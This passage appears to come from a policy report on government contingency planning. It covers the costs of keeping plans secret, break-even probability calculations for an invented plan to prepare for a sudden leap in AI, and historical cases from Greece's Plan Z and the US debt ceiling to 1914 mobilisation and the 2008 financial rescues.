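European officials had stronger reasons for secrecy in 2012, when Greece seemed likely to leave the euro. A small group from the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund wrote a detailed script, known as Plan Z, for rebuilding Greece's financial system if the country left. The Greek newspaper To Vima, summarising the *Financial Times* investigation that revealed the plan, reports that officials feared that SYRIZA, a party opposed to the terms of Greece's rescue loans, would win the coming election. They also feared that a Greek exit would start bank runs in other countries. The officials did not email one another about the plan, according to SAP-Rood, a Belgian left-wing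 group that summarised the same investigation, and almost nobody in Greek politics knew of it.

Greek savers were frightened even without knowing about the plan. *Inside Europe's Plan Z* (Spiegel, 2014) reports that they withdrew more than €3 billion, about 1.5 per cent of the country's yearly output, on Friday 15 June 2012, two days before the election. Publishing a plan for a new and weaker Greek currency that weekend could easily have emptied the banks.

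But the secrecy caused problems. In April 2013 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, told reporters that there was no Plan B, although his own officials had helped to write Plan Z. After the *Financial Times* published its account of the plan in 2014, savers had less reason to believe the next denial. The Greek ministers and officials who would have had to carry out much of the plan would have started learning about it only on the day it was needed.

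According to Dendrinou and Varvitsioti's book *The Last Bluff*, the officials filed their work away under the title "Croatia's Accession to the European Union". A small team of EU economists resumed preparations for Greece leaving the euro in June 2015, when talks over its debts were again close to failure. On 13 July the two sides agreed on a new loan, and Greece kept the euro.

That summer the Greek government was secretly discussing what to do if other countries forced it out. Strohschneider (2016) gives the obvious reasons for the secrecy, including how savers, businesses and speculators were likely to react. Germany's finance ministry, meanwhile, circulated a paper threatening Greece with expulsion, which could work as a threat only if Greece heard about it. In late July, news came out that Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, had made preparations. Fortune (2015) pointed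 out that the critics now attacking the government for having an exit plan had only recently attacked it for not having one. Ministers who expect criticism either way will be tempted not to put their plans in writing.

### A missed payment on American debt

The US Congress sets a limit on how much the federal government may borrow. If the government reaches the limit and Congress does not raise it, the US Treasury eventually runs out of cash to pay its bills, possibly including payments on its bonds. Banks and funds around the world use those bonds as security for loans, so the effects of even a short delay in payment could spread quickly.

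In 2011, Congress came within a day or two of missing the deadline to raise the debt limit. On Monday 1 August, after negotiators had reached a deal but before Congress had passed it, Federal Reserve policymakers reviewed their contingency plans by telephone. The transcript, *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on August 1, 2011* (2011), records an unusually frank discussion of the drawbacks of secrecy.

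Under the plan, the Treasury would keep paying bondholders on time and delay other payments until it had enough cash. Officials had settled the procedures only on Friday evening and finished writing them down on Sunday. Staff had also listed ten steps the central bank could take to calm markets. Five were routine operations in which it would keep accepting bonds with missed payments at market price. The two most extreme were to buy such bonds outright or to swap sound bonds for them.

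Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, said that bankers had asked him whether they should make contingency plans. He had told them they always should, but he was "hamstrung" because he could not say what to plan for. Brian Sack, who managed the Federal Reserve's market operations, said that dealers and clearing firms faced the same difficulty. Their trade association had tried to organise a joint plan without knowing how the government would treat late payments, and had not got far. Louise Roseman, who oversaw payments, said that the Federal Reserve's own systems could cope with a delayed bond payment. The market also depended on other firms' systems, which she said might not cope because their designers had never imagined such a delay.

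Bernanke replied that he would normally want everyone to prepare well in advance, but the Treasury had kept changing its mind, and officials had worried that too much explicit attention might be "destabilizing rather than stabilizing". Silence had not kept markets calm, though an open discussion might have made that week worse. Investors were already moving to safety, and JPMorgan Chase had taken in more than $40 billion of deposits in about a week. William Dudley, the committee's vice chairman, noted that markets had deteriorated even though investors thought a default very unlikely.

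The plan had also suffered from too little attention. Roseman said staff had worked on the payment procedures for months, but senior officials had looked at them seriously only in the last few weeks. The officials then asked whether there was a better approach, and it turned out there was one. Restricting who can see a plan makes it less likely that someone will raise such questions.

The debt limit became urgent again in October 2013. *Potential Policy Responses to the Debt Ceiling* (English and Potter, 2013) reduced the options to nine and warned that buying bonds with missed payments could draw the Federal Reserve into a political fight and put its independence in doubt. *Background Documents and Questions for Discussion of the Debt Ceiling* (English, 2013) asked policymakers when they should make their intentions public, and whether promising to act before any payment was late might calm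 investors. Jerome Powell, then a Federal Reserve governor and later its chairman, called the extreme options "loathsome" but admitted he might accept them in some circumstances.

Axios' *The Fed's playbook for handling a debt ceiling crisis* (2023) reports that Bernanke suggested using the minutes to show investors the committee's thinking, so that they would be better prepared for the next episode. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*, released that November, said that routine operations would continue at market prices and that the central bank might act if markets stopped working properly. They left out the two loathsome options. Quartz wrote that analysts who had wondered whether the central bank would accept such bonds now had "something of an answer". Waiting until the danger had passed let the central bank inform investors before the next crisis without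 alarming them during this one. It also avoided telling Congress that somebody else might deal with the consequences of a default.

The Treasury had another reason to keep quiet. In public it had called paying bondholders first "unworkable". The House Financial Services Committee's *The Obama Administration's Debt Ceiling Subterfuge* (2016) quotes internal emails from September 2013 in which New York Fed staff described the Treasury as "adamant" that it would make those payments. According to another email, Powell told a briefing that the Treasury wanted to "maximize pressure on Congress" by saying little about its plans. New York Fed staff called this secrecy "crazy, counter-productive".

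The committee's Republican staff wrote this account to criticise a Democratic administration, and the full committee never officially adopted it. Jack Lew, the Treasury secretary, insisted that only the president could decide whom to pay and that no president had made that decision. He may have been technically right, since a plan is not a decision. But the emails suggest that the Treasury withheld information from banks partly to gain an advantage over Congress. Officials who ask for secrecy should have to say whether it protects the public or a negotiating position.

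### Does planning make the event likelier?

In some crises, beliefs alone can cause the harm. A bank might owe £1,000 to each of 100 savers and hold £30,000 in cash and £70,000 in sound loans. In a hurried sale, the loans would fetch only 60 per cent of their value, or £42,000. If 30 savers ask for their money, the bank pays them and carries on. If all 100 ask at once, it can raise only £72,000, and the last 28 get nothing. A saver who expects the others to withdraw their money is therefore right to do the same, even though nothing was wrong with the bank. Dudley said much the same of American money markets in 2011, arguing that "if everyone thinks the market's going to fail, the market will fail."

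He saw this as a reason to announce support. Suppose the central bank promises to lend the imaginary bank £70,000 against its loans. The bank could then pay every saver in full, so nobody has to rush to withdraw, and the central bank may never have to lend anything. If the authorities instead publish a plan to convert everyone's savings into a weaker currency, savers have a strong reason to withdraw their money first, which makes a run more likely. This is why the Bank of England could advertise its auctions and why European officials hid Plan Z.

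People's beliefs affect the spread of a virus only through their behaviour, and a published plan mostly helps because people learn in advance what to do. A referendum is harder to classify. A plan for leaving the EU might have frightened some voters and persuaded others that leaving was manageable. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger, but refusing to plan did not prevent a vote to leave.

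The four cases are not enough to show how often publicity about a plan causes the event it was made for. Europe had a plan for Greece leaving the euro, and Greece never left, but officials kept the plan secret while it mattered. Project Bookend leaked 13 months before the referendum, and too much happened in between to isolate the leak's effect.

A planner can still work out how far publicity would have to raise the chance of the event to cancel the plan's benefit. Suppose the invented government's sudden leap in AI would do £50 billion of damage, and a published plan would cut that by a fifth, to £40 billion. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the average loss without the plan is £500 million a year. With the plan, the average loss reaches that level only if publicity raises the chance to 1.25 per cent. If the chance starts at 10 per cent, it would have to rise to 12.5 per cent. In both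 cases the chance must rise by a quarter, leaving aside the plan's running costs. In general, a plan that cuts the damage by a share *s* breaks even when publicity multiplies the chance by 1/(1 − *s*). The officials can use this test even though their advisers disagree about the chance itself.

A leaked currency plan could easily fail that test within a day, but a plan for fast AI progress seems unlikely to. In this respect, fast AI progress is more like a virus than a bank run. The speed of AI research depends on computing power, researchers and ideas, and drafting an emergency order adds to none of these. Senior people at AI companies also already discuss an intelligence explosion in public, so a government that prepares for one is not giving away a secret.

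However, some reactions to such a plan would depend on beliefs. A company that reads about a coming restriction might release its system early to avoid it. A rival government might conclude that a leap in AI was close and speed up its own programme. If the plan promised that the state would pay for the damage after an AI accident, companies would have less reason to be careful, unless the state also charged them for it. These reactions deserve attention, but most would take weeks or months, so officials would often have time to notice and respond. Savers can empty a bank in a day, so any part of the plan that deals with financial panic needs the same care as other plans for banks.

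### Choosing how much to publish

Between full publication and complete secrecy, an institution can publish an outline, or keep the plan secret and let a trusted outsider inspect it.

| Choice | Cost in credibility | Cost in usability |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Small, if people think the institution could do what it describes | Opponents can study the plan and look for ways round it |
| Public in outline | Outsiders have to trust that the details exist | Outsiders know their role but can't practise all of it |
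| Secret but audited | Outsiders have to trust the auditor | Only the people in the secret can prepare |
| Fully secret | A plan nobody has heard of reassures nobody, and an exposed denial damages later ones | Outsiders start learning on the day, and faults go unnoticed |

An audit can catch some of the faults that secrecy hides, such as an expired legal power, but the auditor has to be in place from the beginning. The House committee needed almost two years and a subpoena to get the New York Fed's papers, and by then it was looking for evidence against the administration instead of ways to improve the plan. An auditor also cannot teach a bank or an AI company its part in the plan. Companies outside the US government's undisclosed framework for testing AI models would have the same problem if they ever had to follow it at short notice.

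Suppose that seven of the twelve elements in the invented fast-AI plan depend on people outside government. For example, AI companies have to hand over new systems for testing, and hospitals need a substitute ready in case the government shuts down a system they use. Those seven elements cost about £1.7 million each, or nearly £12 million of the yearly £20 million budget. If the plan is fully secret, the people outside government won't have prepared their part, and the government will spend most of its budget on incomplete arrangements.

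Its ministers therefore publish an outline that covers the plan's existence, the legal powers it would use and what companies and hospitals would have to do. They keep secret the known weaknesses of critical computer systems and the details of any emergency support for banks. A parliamentary committee with security clearance inspects the secret part every year. Staff who are asked about it may truthfully say that the government prepares for several events it does not expect, and that some details are confidential.

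## Deciding how much to prepare

The ministers in the invented government have agreed to publish an outline of the plan, but the finance ministry has not yet agreed to pay £20 million a year for it. Preparation comes in degrees, from a short memo to a full warehouse with staff on call, and officials have to justify each further step separately. The finance ministry may instead see the request as a choice between having a plan and having none.

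### Four levels of detail

US commanders can plan for a contingency at any of four levels of detail, which the Army War College's *Contingency Plans* defines.

| Level | What planners produce | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commander's estimate | Several possible courses of action, perhaps only in a memo or briefing | Choosing one and planning it |
| 2. Base plan | How the mission would work, the main forces, their support and an expected timeline | Normally the annexes and the movement schedule |
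| 3. Concept plan | A shortened operation plan, sometimes with a movement schedule | Sometimes a good deal of expansion or alteration |
| 4. Operation plan | A complete plan with every annex, the specific forces and resources, and a movement schedule | Adapting it to events |

The movement schedule lists which units and supplies travel, in what order and when. At the fourth level, planners also estimate when everything will have arrived.

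*Joint Planning* lists the same four levels and notes that planning in a crisis follows the same process as planning in quiet times but is almost always short of time. Each successive level leaves planners less to do in a crisis. A commander's estimate identifies the options in advance. A base plan also settles the general approach and the main forces, and a concept plan completes much of the writing. A full operation plan includes the scheduling as well, which is slow because a ship assigned to one unit is not available to another.

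More detailed plans take more staff. A few planners can write a commander's estimate, but a full operation plan needs specialists in transport, supply, medicine and intelligence from several headquarters. Around 2000, American planners commonly took 18 to 24 months to write one. Planners also have to revise a full plan whenever a unit moves or changes its equipment, so it makes sense to keep plans this detailed for only a few contingencies.

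A detailed plan does not guarantee readiness, because the forces named in a military operation plan may be busy elsewhere when the order comes. To be ready, a civilian government has to pay for people and supplies as well as written plans.

### The break-even chance

Mukunda (2026), in *Americans are better preppers than their government*, argues that protection against disaster might be expensive but pays. That depends on the protection. Officials can make a rough check by comparing the loss a plan would avert in an average year with what it would cost in an average year. Preparing pays if

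*p* × *q* × *r* × *L* > *C* + *f* × *A*

On the left, *p* is the yearly chance of the event, *q* the chance that the plan works when the government uses it, *r* the share of the loss that a working plan prevents, and *L* the loss. On the right, *C* is the plan's yearly cost, *f* the yearly chance that the government activates it by mistake, and *A* the cost of that mistake.

In the invented example used earlier, the officials behind the fast-AI plan estimated that a sudden leap in AI would cause £50 billion in damage and assumed that their plan would avert a fifth of it. For the budget, they raise the damage estimate to £100 billion to include lost output in later years. The finance ministry assumes that an untested plan would avert only 5 per cent of the damage, or £5 billion.

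If the plan always works and nobody ever activates it by mistake, it pays when *p* × £5 billion is more than £20 million. The break-even chance is 0.4 per cent a year, or once in 250 years. But governments make such mistakes, as the American government did in 1976 when it vaccinated some 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The officials put the chance of a false activation at 1 per cent a year and its cost at £1 billion, because hospitals and businesses would lose systems they rely on. That adds £10 million to the average yearly cost and raises the break-even chance to 0.6 per cent a year, which is a chance of nearly 6 per cent over ten years.

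The government's advisers give estimates of the yearly chance that range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. They only have to decide whether it is above or below 0.6 per cent, because the budget depends only on that.

If a false activation were five times as likely, the break-even chance would rise to 1.4 per cent, so a carelessly set trigger could cost more than the plan itself. If the plan worked only half the time, the break-even chance would be 1.2 per cent, and *q*, the chance that the plan works, tends to fall over the years if nobody maintains it.

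The formula compares averages, but ministers may reasonably spend more on preparing than the average loss it would prevent. Households insure their homes even though insurers, on average, collect more than they pay out, because losing a house is much worse than paying a premium every year. A country that loses £100 billion at once is in a similar position, though a large country can borrow to spread the loss over time.

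### Paying for the next step

A plan can pass this test as a whole and still include steps that are not worth their cost. The officials therefore price the invented plan at four levels modelled on the military ones. The third level is the £20 million plan with its twelve elements. They leave out false activations to keep the comparison simple.

| Invented level | Yearly cost | Loss averted | Break-even chance, whole plan | Break-even chance, latest step |
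|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Memo setting out options | £1m | £1bn | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2. Outline with agreed roles | £4m | £2.5bn | 0.16% | 0.2% |
| 3. Drafted orders and a trained team | £20m | £5bn | 0.4% | 0.64% |
| 4. Full schedule, with staff and supplies on standby | £80m | £6bn | 1.3% | 6% |

An adviser who puts the yearly chance at 2 per cent should stop at the third level. Moving up to the fourth costs another £60 million a year and averts only another £1 billion, which at a 2 per cent chance is worth £20 million a year. This is true even though the fourth level's total benefit exceeds its total cost at any chance above 1.3 per cent. The memo is worth writing even for someone who thinks the chance is only slightly above one in 1,000, which is a good reason not to forbid planning altogether.

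### What would have to be true

In October 2025 RAND published a report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger that applies similar reasoning to AI. They explored what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes the report's scenarios, which the two researchers based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The scenarios' costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more.

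That range greatly affects the budget. The invented government's plan costs an average of £30 million a year and averts 5 per cent of the loss, so preparing for a £1 billion incident would be justified only if the yearly chance of one were at least 60 per cent. The threshold falls to 6 per cent for a £10 billion incident and 0.06 per cent for a £1 trillion one. A plan meant for smaller incidents has to be much cheaper or much more effective, unless those incidents happen in most years.

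Prevention lowers *p*, whereas a contingency plan reduces the damage without changing *p*. If the annual chance of a £100 billion loss is 0.6 per cent, a measure that halves that chance is worth £300 million a year, ten times as much as the plan. But a government may have little influence over AI companies in other countries, in which case it may be able to reduce only its own losses.

The largest sums economists have proposed are for prevention. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of national output every year, depending on how well the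 spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 per cent was justified, even when he placed no value on future generations. For comparison, he estimates that the United States lost around 4 per cent of its output to lockdowns and other health measures at the height of the Covid-19 pandemic (Stanford GSB 2026).

The amount worth spending depends heavily on how much of the risk the spending removes. By the same calculation, removing only a tenth of the 1 per cent risk would be worth $10,000 per person, or roughly 0.6 per cent of output a year for twenty years. Spending that removed none of the risk would be wasted, however great the danger. Officials cannot use Jones's figures to defend the invented plan, because it does nothing to stop the leap from happening.

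### Cheap steps that save time later

A government that will not pay for the fourth level now can still shorten the time it would take to reach it. Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, when more is known.

In the invented government, standby arrangements would take 18 months to set up from nothing, because officials would have to choose sites, vet staff and negotiate with suppliers. They spend £2 million of the yearly £20 million on doing the slowest of this work in advance, which leaves three months of work. If signposts then give six months' warning of a leap in AI, the arrangements will be ready in time. Without the early work, the arrangements would be a year late, and AI advancing at ten times today's pace would make ten years' worth of progress in that year.

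If the warning comes early enough in half of all cases, the £2 million a year saves, on average, half of the £1 billion that standby arrangements would save. That spending breaks even if the outcome has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year, compared with 6 per cent for keeping everything on standby all the time. Signposts will sometimes mislead. If the government spends £60 million on a false warning once every 20 years, that adds an average of £3 million a year and raises the break-even chance to 1 per cent.

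Preparing partway and finishing later works only if there is enough warning. Two months' notice leaves no time to finish, so officials have to pay in full beforehand for whatever they would need in the first days of such an event.

Some early steps mostly involve getting people to meet. CNAS (2025), an American think tank that works on national security, recommends regular tabletop exercises, in which officials, companies and non-profit groups talk through an invented crisis. It also recommends including AI companies in a centre for sharing information about threats, and setting up a permanent process for learning from incidents. A government can take all of these steps without deciding in advance how it would respond to a leap in AI.

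Governments may also need to prepare for AI progress that is slower or less reliable than they expect. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, Price (2026) warns that if employers and governments assume permanent automation is near, training and career routes could collapse, leaving too few people for essential work. A government can fund a reserve of trained workers without predicting when automation will come. Closing a training college may save money every year, but reopening it and training the first students could take most of a decade.

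### Measures that pay in most futures

Some preparations are useful whether or not the unlikely event happens. For example, a team that can assess AI systems can also advise hospitals on which ones to buy. Other preparations, such as an emergency order to withdraw an AI system from use, are useful only if they are needed.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used this distinction in choosing 23 measures to prepare for the automation of AI research. Its criteria included that a measure should have some benefit even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely, and that it should minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI. In two of the measures, companies would share information about research automation and Congress would require companies to report incidents. Both would also help a government that expects slow progress.

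Suppose that four of the invented plan's twelve elements are useful enough day to day to justify their combined cost of about £6.7 million a year. The expected benefit in the unlikely event then has to cover only the remaining £13.3 million and the £10 million for false activations, which lowers the break-even chance from 0.6 to about 0.47 per cent. The finance ministry should check claims of everyday usefulness, since any department asking for money can find an everyday use for what it wants. It should also ask whether staff with everyday jobs could leave them in an emergency.

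If officials fund only measures that are useful in most futures, they will tend to leave out insurance, meaning measures such as emergency powers and backup systems that matter most in the worst case. It is better to list the two kinds separately and, only for the insurance, to require an estimate of how likely the outcome must be for the measure to be worth its cost.

Jackson makes a broader case for resilience, arguing that damaging AI accidents may become routine. In his example, one competitor gets advanced AI first, and another gets it later but suffers 5 per cent less from accidents. To illustrate with invented figures, if AI brings each of two countries £100 billion a year and accidents cost the leader £98 billion, the leader gains £2 billion a year and the follower £6.9 billion, so the follower makes up a five-year head start in about two years. But if accidents cost the leader only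 £20 billion, the follower closes the gap by only £1 billion a year and needs 400 years to catch up. The example is persuasive if accidents consume nearly all of AI's benefits, but, as Jackson acknowledges, it gives much less reason to expect a competitive advantage from resilience if accidents cost little.

### Objections to the arithmetic

A large enough loss can make almost any spending appear worthwhile. Howard objects in *Apocalyptomania* that if people give human extinction an infinite negative value, the risk outweighs every other consideration, however unlikely it is. In the formula, an infinite *L* would justify any cost. It would also justify the opposite policy, if someone could imagine even a tiny chance of that policy preventing extinction instead.

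A finite loss can cause the same problem. If the chance of the loss is one in a billion a year, a plan that averts 5 per cent of a loss of a million trillion pounds is worth £50 million a year. The invented plan would pass easily, even though nobody had learned anything about the danger.

The case for the plan does not depend on such numbers. It assumes a loss of £100 billion, less than the British government spent on its response to Covid-19, and the plan would break even at a probability of about one in 170. Officials can protect themselves by capping the loss at damage they can list item by item, and by rejecting any plan that passes only at probabilities too small to distinguish from zero with evidence. If extinction is a real danger, a cap leaves out part of the harm, but that seems acceptable for a £20 million plan. Howard is objecting to an argument for not going ahead with AI at all,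 which would cost vastly more, and in that case the size of the imagined loss could settle the question by itself.

A second complaint, that all the inputs are guesses, is correct, and their errors multiply. If the plan works only half the time, and both the share of the loss it averts and the loss itself are half what officials expected, the break-even chance rises from 0.6 to 4.8 per cent. If the plan always works and both the share and the loss are double what they expected, the chance falls to 0.15 per cent. Across this whole range, the adviser who believes in a 10 per cent chance should support the plan and the one who believes in 0.1 per cent should oppose it. For estimates between 0.15 and 4.8 per cent, the formula gives no clear answer and ministers have to use their judgement. The experts' estimate of roughly 4 per cent a year for an AI disaster does not remove that need, because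 an accident that killed 50 people would count towards that figure.

Officials can improve some of these guesses. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That would give officials a better estimate of *L* and a list of who would bear the loss. They would still have to estimate *p* from other evidence and *r* by rehearsing the plan.

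Planning for one unlikely event also takes money and people away from planning for others. British pandemic planners, for example, concentrated on influenza and neglected other viruses. Twenty million pounds is a small sum for a government, but the government may have only a few dozen people who understand both AI and emergency law, and its ministers have little spare time.

The finance ministry can include this cost by asking what else it could do with the money. If the best rejected proposal would avert £3 of losses for every £1 spent, the £20 million fast-AI plan has to avert at least £70 million of losses in an average year, £60 million to match that proposal and £10 million to cover false activations. The break-even chance is then 1.4 per cent. The ministers in this example think the chance is probably higher than that, though well below 6 per cent, so they approve the £20 million and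 refuse to pay for permanent standby.

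## Writing a plan that can be carried out at once and changed on the day

The invented government has approved £20 million a year for a trained team and some drafted orders, but officials still have to write down who does what. The people who carry out the plan may never have met those who wrote it, and may open it for the first time at two in the morning. It should tell them who can give the order, which law allows it, where the money comes from and whom to call. It should also include texts ready to send, a list of tasks for the first day, the points at which ministers can stop, and instructions for what to do if an assumption proves false.

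A detailed plan saves time when the crisis resembles the one its writers imagined, but in a different crisis staff can lose time working out which instructions still apply.

### Orders ready to send

Before the First World War, British officials compiled a War Book for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers together with the heads of the armed forces. The book listed what each department would do as war approached and once it began. Clerks kept telegrams drafted and addressed, and printers kept royal proclamations set in type. The foreign secretary, who would know most about the diplomatic situation, was to advise the Cabinet when to take precautions. He was also supposed to warn the Admiralty and the War Office beforehand so that they had time to get ready.

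The Cabinet began the first stage, the "Precautionary Period", on 29 July 1914. History Today's *Spying for the Kaiser* credits pressure from Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy. It reports that the warning telegram went to every naval squadron. After lunch the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, sent the army the same warning, and by half past three soldiers were being recalled from leave. Churchill's own account, reprinted in History Weblog's *Churchill Issues Official Warning to Fleet* (2019), mentions guards on bridges, searches of steamers and watchers along the coast. He thought the preparations "in every respect thorough and comprehensive", but he was not a neutral judge of his own government's work.

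The precautionary stage did not commit Britain to fight. Many ministers still opposed joining the war on 29 July, and they could agree to guard the harbours without settling that question. A separate telegram began the war stage on 4 August. Ministers also changed the army's plan to send six infantry divisions and a cavalry division to France. On 6 August the Cabinet decided to keep two of the infantry divisions at home for the time being, and the rest left on the railway timetable the army had already drawn up.

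The War Book did not cover everything. On the day the precautions began, Churchill was still instructing his officers that the main duty of British aircraft was to fight enemy aircraft. The book was also little help with the banking panic that came with the war. The Treasury improvised by extending a bank holiday to four days while it had small banknotes printed, the first of them on paper meant for postage stamps.

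### Places to stop

The German army's plan in 1914 was very detailed but hard to change. It sent most of the army west to attack France through Belgium, even if the war began in the east. On 1 August a telegram from London led Kaiser Wilhelm II to believe that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the army east against Russia instead. Moltke answered that this was impossible. The railway staff had scheduled about 11,000 trains, and the army had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern deployment the year before. Later that evening another message from London ended the Kaiser's hope of British neutrality, and the original plan went ahead.

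After the war, Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on the military railways, argued that his staff could have moved four of the seven western armies east by the middle of August. If Staab was right, the obstacle was Moltke's unwillingness to try. But the Kaiser had no alternative schedule to show Moltke, so he had to accept the expert's answer.

Tsar Nicholas II had faced the same problem in Russia three days earlier. On 29 July he cancelled an order for general mobilisation because he wanted to call up only the forces facing Austria-Hungary. His generals had no workable plan for that, and they warned that a partial call-up would disrupt a full one later. He gave way the next day and ordered general mobilisation.

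Germany's plan also required troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days of mobilising. Other countries could call up their armies and wait at the frontier, but Germany could not wait without abandoning its plan. The German chancellor appears to have learned about this attack only on 31 July.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor blamed the timetables for the war. Others reply that the leaders understood what mobilisation meant and chose it anyway. Whichever view is right, the Kaiser and the Tsar both looked for a smaller step at the last moment, but neither had a plan for one.

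Adding a smaller first step could reduce what the invented government loses when it activates its fast-AI plan by mistake. Its officials estimated earlier that mistaken activations would cost £1 billion each and an average of £10 million a year. Suppose they add a first stage in which AI companies only pause new releases, at a cost of £100 million, and that half of all mistakes are discovered before anyone withdraws a system already in use. The average mistake would then cost £550 million, or £5.5 million a year, and the plan's break-even chance would fall from 0.6 to about 0.5 per cent a year. Ministers should be able to skip the extra stage, however, because it takes time. If it delays the withdrawal of a dangerous system by a week when AI is advancing at ten times today's pace, AI will advance as much during the delay as it would in ten weeks at today's pace.

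### What an unfinished plan can do

In 1990 the US command responsible for the Middle East was rewriting its plan for defending the Arabian peninsula. The new version, numbered 1002-90, dealt with Iraq, whereas earlier ones had dealt mainly with a Soviet attack. *OPLAN 1002*, a history of the plan, describes a war game that tested the forces available under the existing plan. Its findings, which began to emerge in February, showed that American troops could not arrive in time to resist an Iraqi invasion if they set out only once fighting had begun, and that they would be too lightly armed.

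The command issued an outline of the new plan in April and rehearsed it in July at a mock headquarters in Florida. In the exercise, called Internal Look, 300,000 Iraqi troops were massing to invade the peninsula, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Instant Thunder and the Roots of Desert Storm* (2026). American intelligence began to detect signs of a real Iraqi attack around 21 July. Staff officers were astonished that Iraq's movements closely matched their script. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August.

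The staff therefore had a defensive concept, a good idea of which forces they needed, and recent practice working together on this problem. Some supplies were in place too, since the Marines kept equipment aboard ships in the Indian Ocean. But the planners had not built the movement schedule, and had to do so while units were already leaving. The United States also needed Saudi Arabia's permission to send troops, which King Fahd gave on 6 August.

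The plan was for defence, so nearly everything about the later attack on Iraq was new. Soon after the invasion, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the command, asked the Air Force to plan an air campaign, and a small group in the Pentagon produced the first version within days. Army planners also began work on a ground offensive, and in November President George H. W. Bush announced that he was sending more troops to make one possible. By the time the attack began in January 1991, the United States had assembled more than 1,300 aircraft. The command finished plan 1002-90 in April 1991, after the war ended.

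The staff chose the right enemy, and the war game exposed the plan's weak point, which was that troops had to start moving before the attack. The troops did not, but the Iraqi army happened to stop at the Saudi border, which gave the United States more than five months to bring in the heavier forces it lacked. If Iraq had kept going, the rehearsal would have helped much less. A plan that depends on early warning needs a second set of instructions for when there is none, even if those instructions mean giving up some ground.

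### Legal powers and draft documents

Officials cannot improvise a legal power the way a general can improvise a movement schedule. Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt (2018), in *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*, point out that a government may do only what the law permits, while a company may do anything the law does not forbid. The three were the chief lawyers of the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the US Treasury during the 2008 financial crisis.

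The New York Fed's lawyers had been collecting emergency documents since the early 1990s in what they called the Doomsday Book. The public can now read part of it because Kuvvet asked the bank for it in 2022, as he describes in *What Is in the Federal Reserve's Doomsday Book?* (2024). The version he received, the New York Fed's *Doomsday Book* (2006), contains loan agreements with the details left open, draft resolutions for the bank's directors and for the Federal Reserve Board, and a draft announcement of a bank holiday in New York. It also contains legal opinions on which loans and payments the bank has the power to make, contact lists, and, for some agreements, the names of the lawyers who know them best.

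Its compilers kept complete paper copies in three places and put the documents on CD-ROM in case the power or the network failed, though they noted that the book still assumed working computers and printers. They also recorded practical limits, such as that the New York Fed could probably process only 20 to 30 outgoing payments a day for an emergency borrower that had no online connection to it. A lawyer who did not know that might promise a failing firm a service the bank could not provide.

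The introduction warns that each crisis is unique and that the book is not an "off-the-shelf" solution. It recommends starting from the short loan agreement, but the book keeps the longer one because some of its clauses might be useful. The New York Fed also kept an obsolete agreement for settling currency trades as a model for similar arrangements. This seems a sensible way to combine speed with flexibility, because the lawyers did the slow research and drafting in advance and left out general advice on what to do.

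Planners found it hard to judge what they could leave out. In 1999 the editor removed a memo on the risks of lending to firms already in bankruptcy, because such a loan seemed implausible and a competent lawyer could give the same advice "off the cuff". A later edition put the memo back.

In March 2008, the investment bank Bear Stearns was about to run out of cash. The Federal Reserve could lend to it only under an emergency power that normally required the votes of five of the Board's seven governors. Two seats were vacant, and one of the five remaining governors was travelling and out of reach, which could have stopped the rescue. Alvarez and colleagues explain that a law passed after the attacks of September 11 allowed a unanimous vote of fewer governors when the others were unavailable. The four available governors approved the loan, the Federal Reserve's first to a firm outside banking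 since the 1930s. That change in the law is the first item in the Doomsday Book's notes on legal developments.

The rescue of the insurer AIG in September 2008 went beyond what the lawyers had prepared. On the day of the rescue, the New York Fed hired Davis Polk, a law firm that had been advising JPMorgan, according to Insurance Journal's *Goldman, JPMorgan CEOs Pursued Private Rescue for AIG* (2014). AIG needed cash so urgently that the New York Fed sent it billions of dollars before the documents were complete, the Fed's chief lawyer later testified, according to American Bankruptcy Institute's *N.Y. Fed Lawyer Says AIG Got Billions Without Paperwork*. In return for an $85 billion loan, the government took about 80 per cent of AIG's shares. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, told a court that he knew of "substantial back-and-forth" over whether the Federal Reserve could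 hold shares directly (Insurance Journal, 2014).

Shareholders sued, and that question became one of the two main issues in *Starr International Company, Inc v. USA* (2015), heard in the Court of Federal Claims. The judge found that the Federal Reserve had no power to take the shares, but he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the government's help. An appeal court dismissed the claim in 2017, ruling that the shareholders had no right to bring it. The government paid the shareholders nothing, but it spent six years defending a condition it had settled in a hurry. A plan should list both the help ministers are likely to give and the conditions they are likely to want, and identify any conditions whose legality the lawyers doubt.

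### Asking for one method and using another

The Bear Stearns rescue also led the US Treasury to plan for something worse. Two of its officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass". Bank Director's *Break the Glass* recounts that in April 2008 they and Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, took it to Ben Bernanke at the Federal Reserve. The memo set out four ways to strengthen banks short of capital: the government could buy their bad mortgage assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with loans that it guaranteed. The memo described a fund of $500 billion, at a time when American financial firms' mortgage losses were estimated at about $250 billion.

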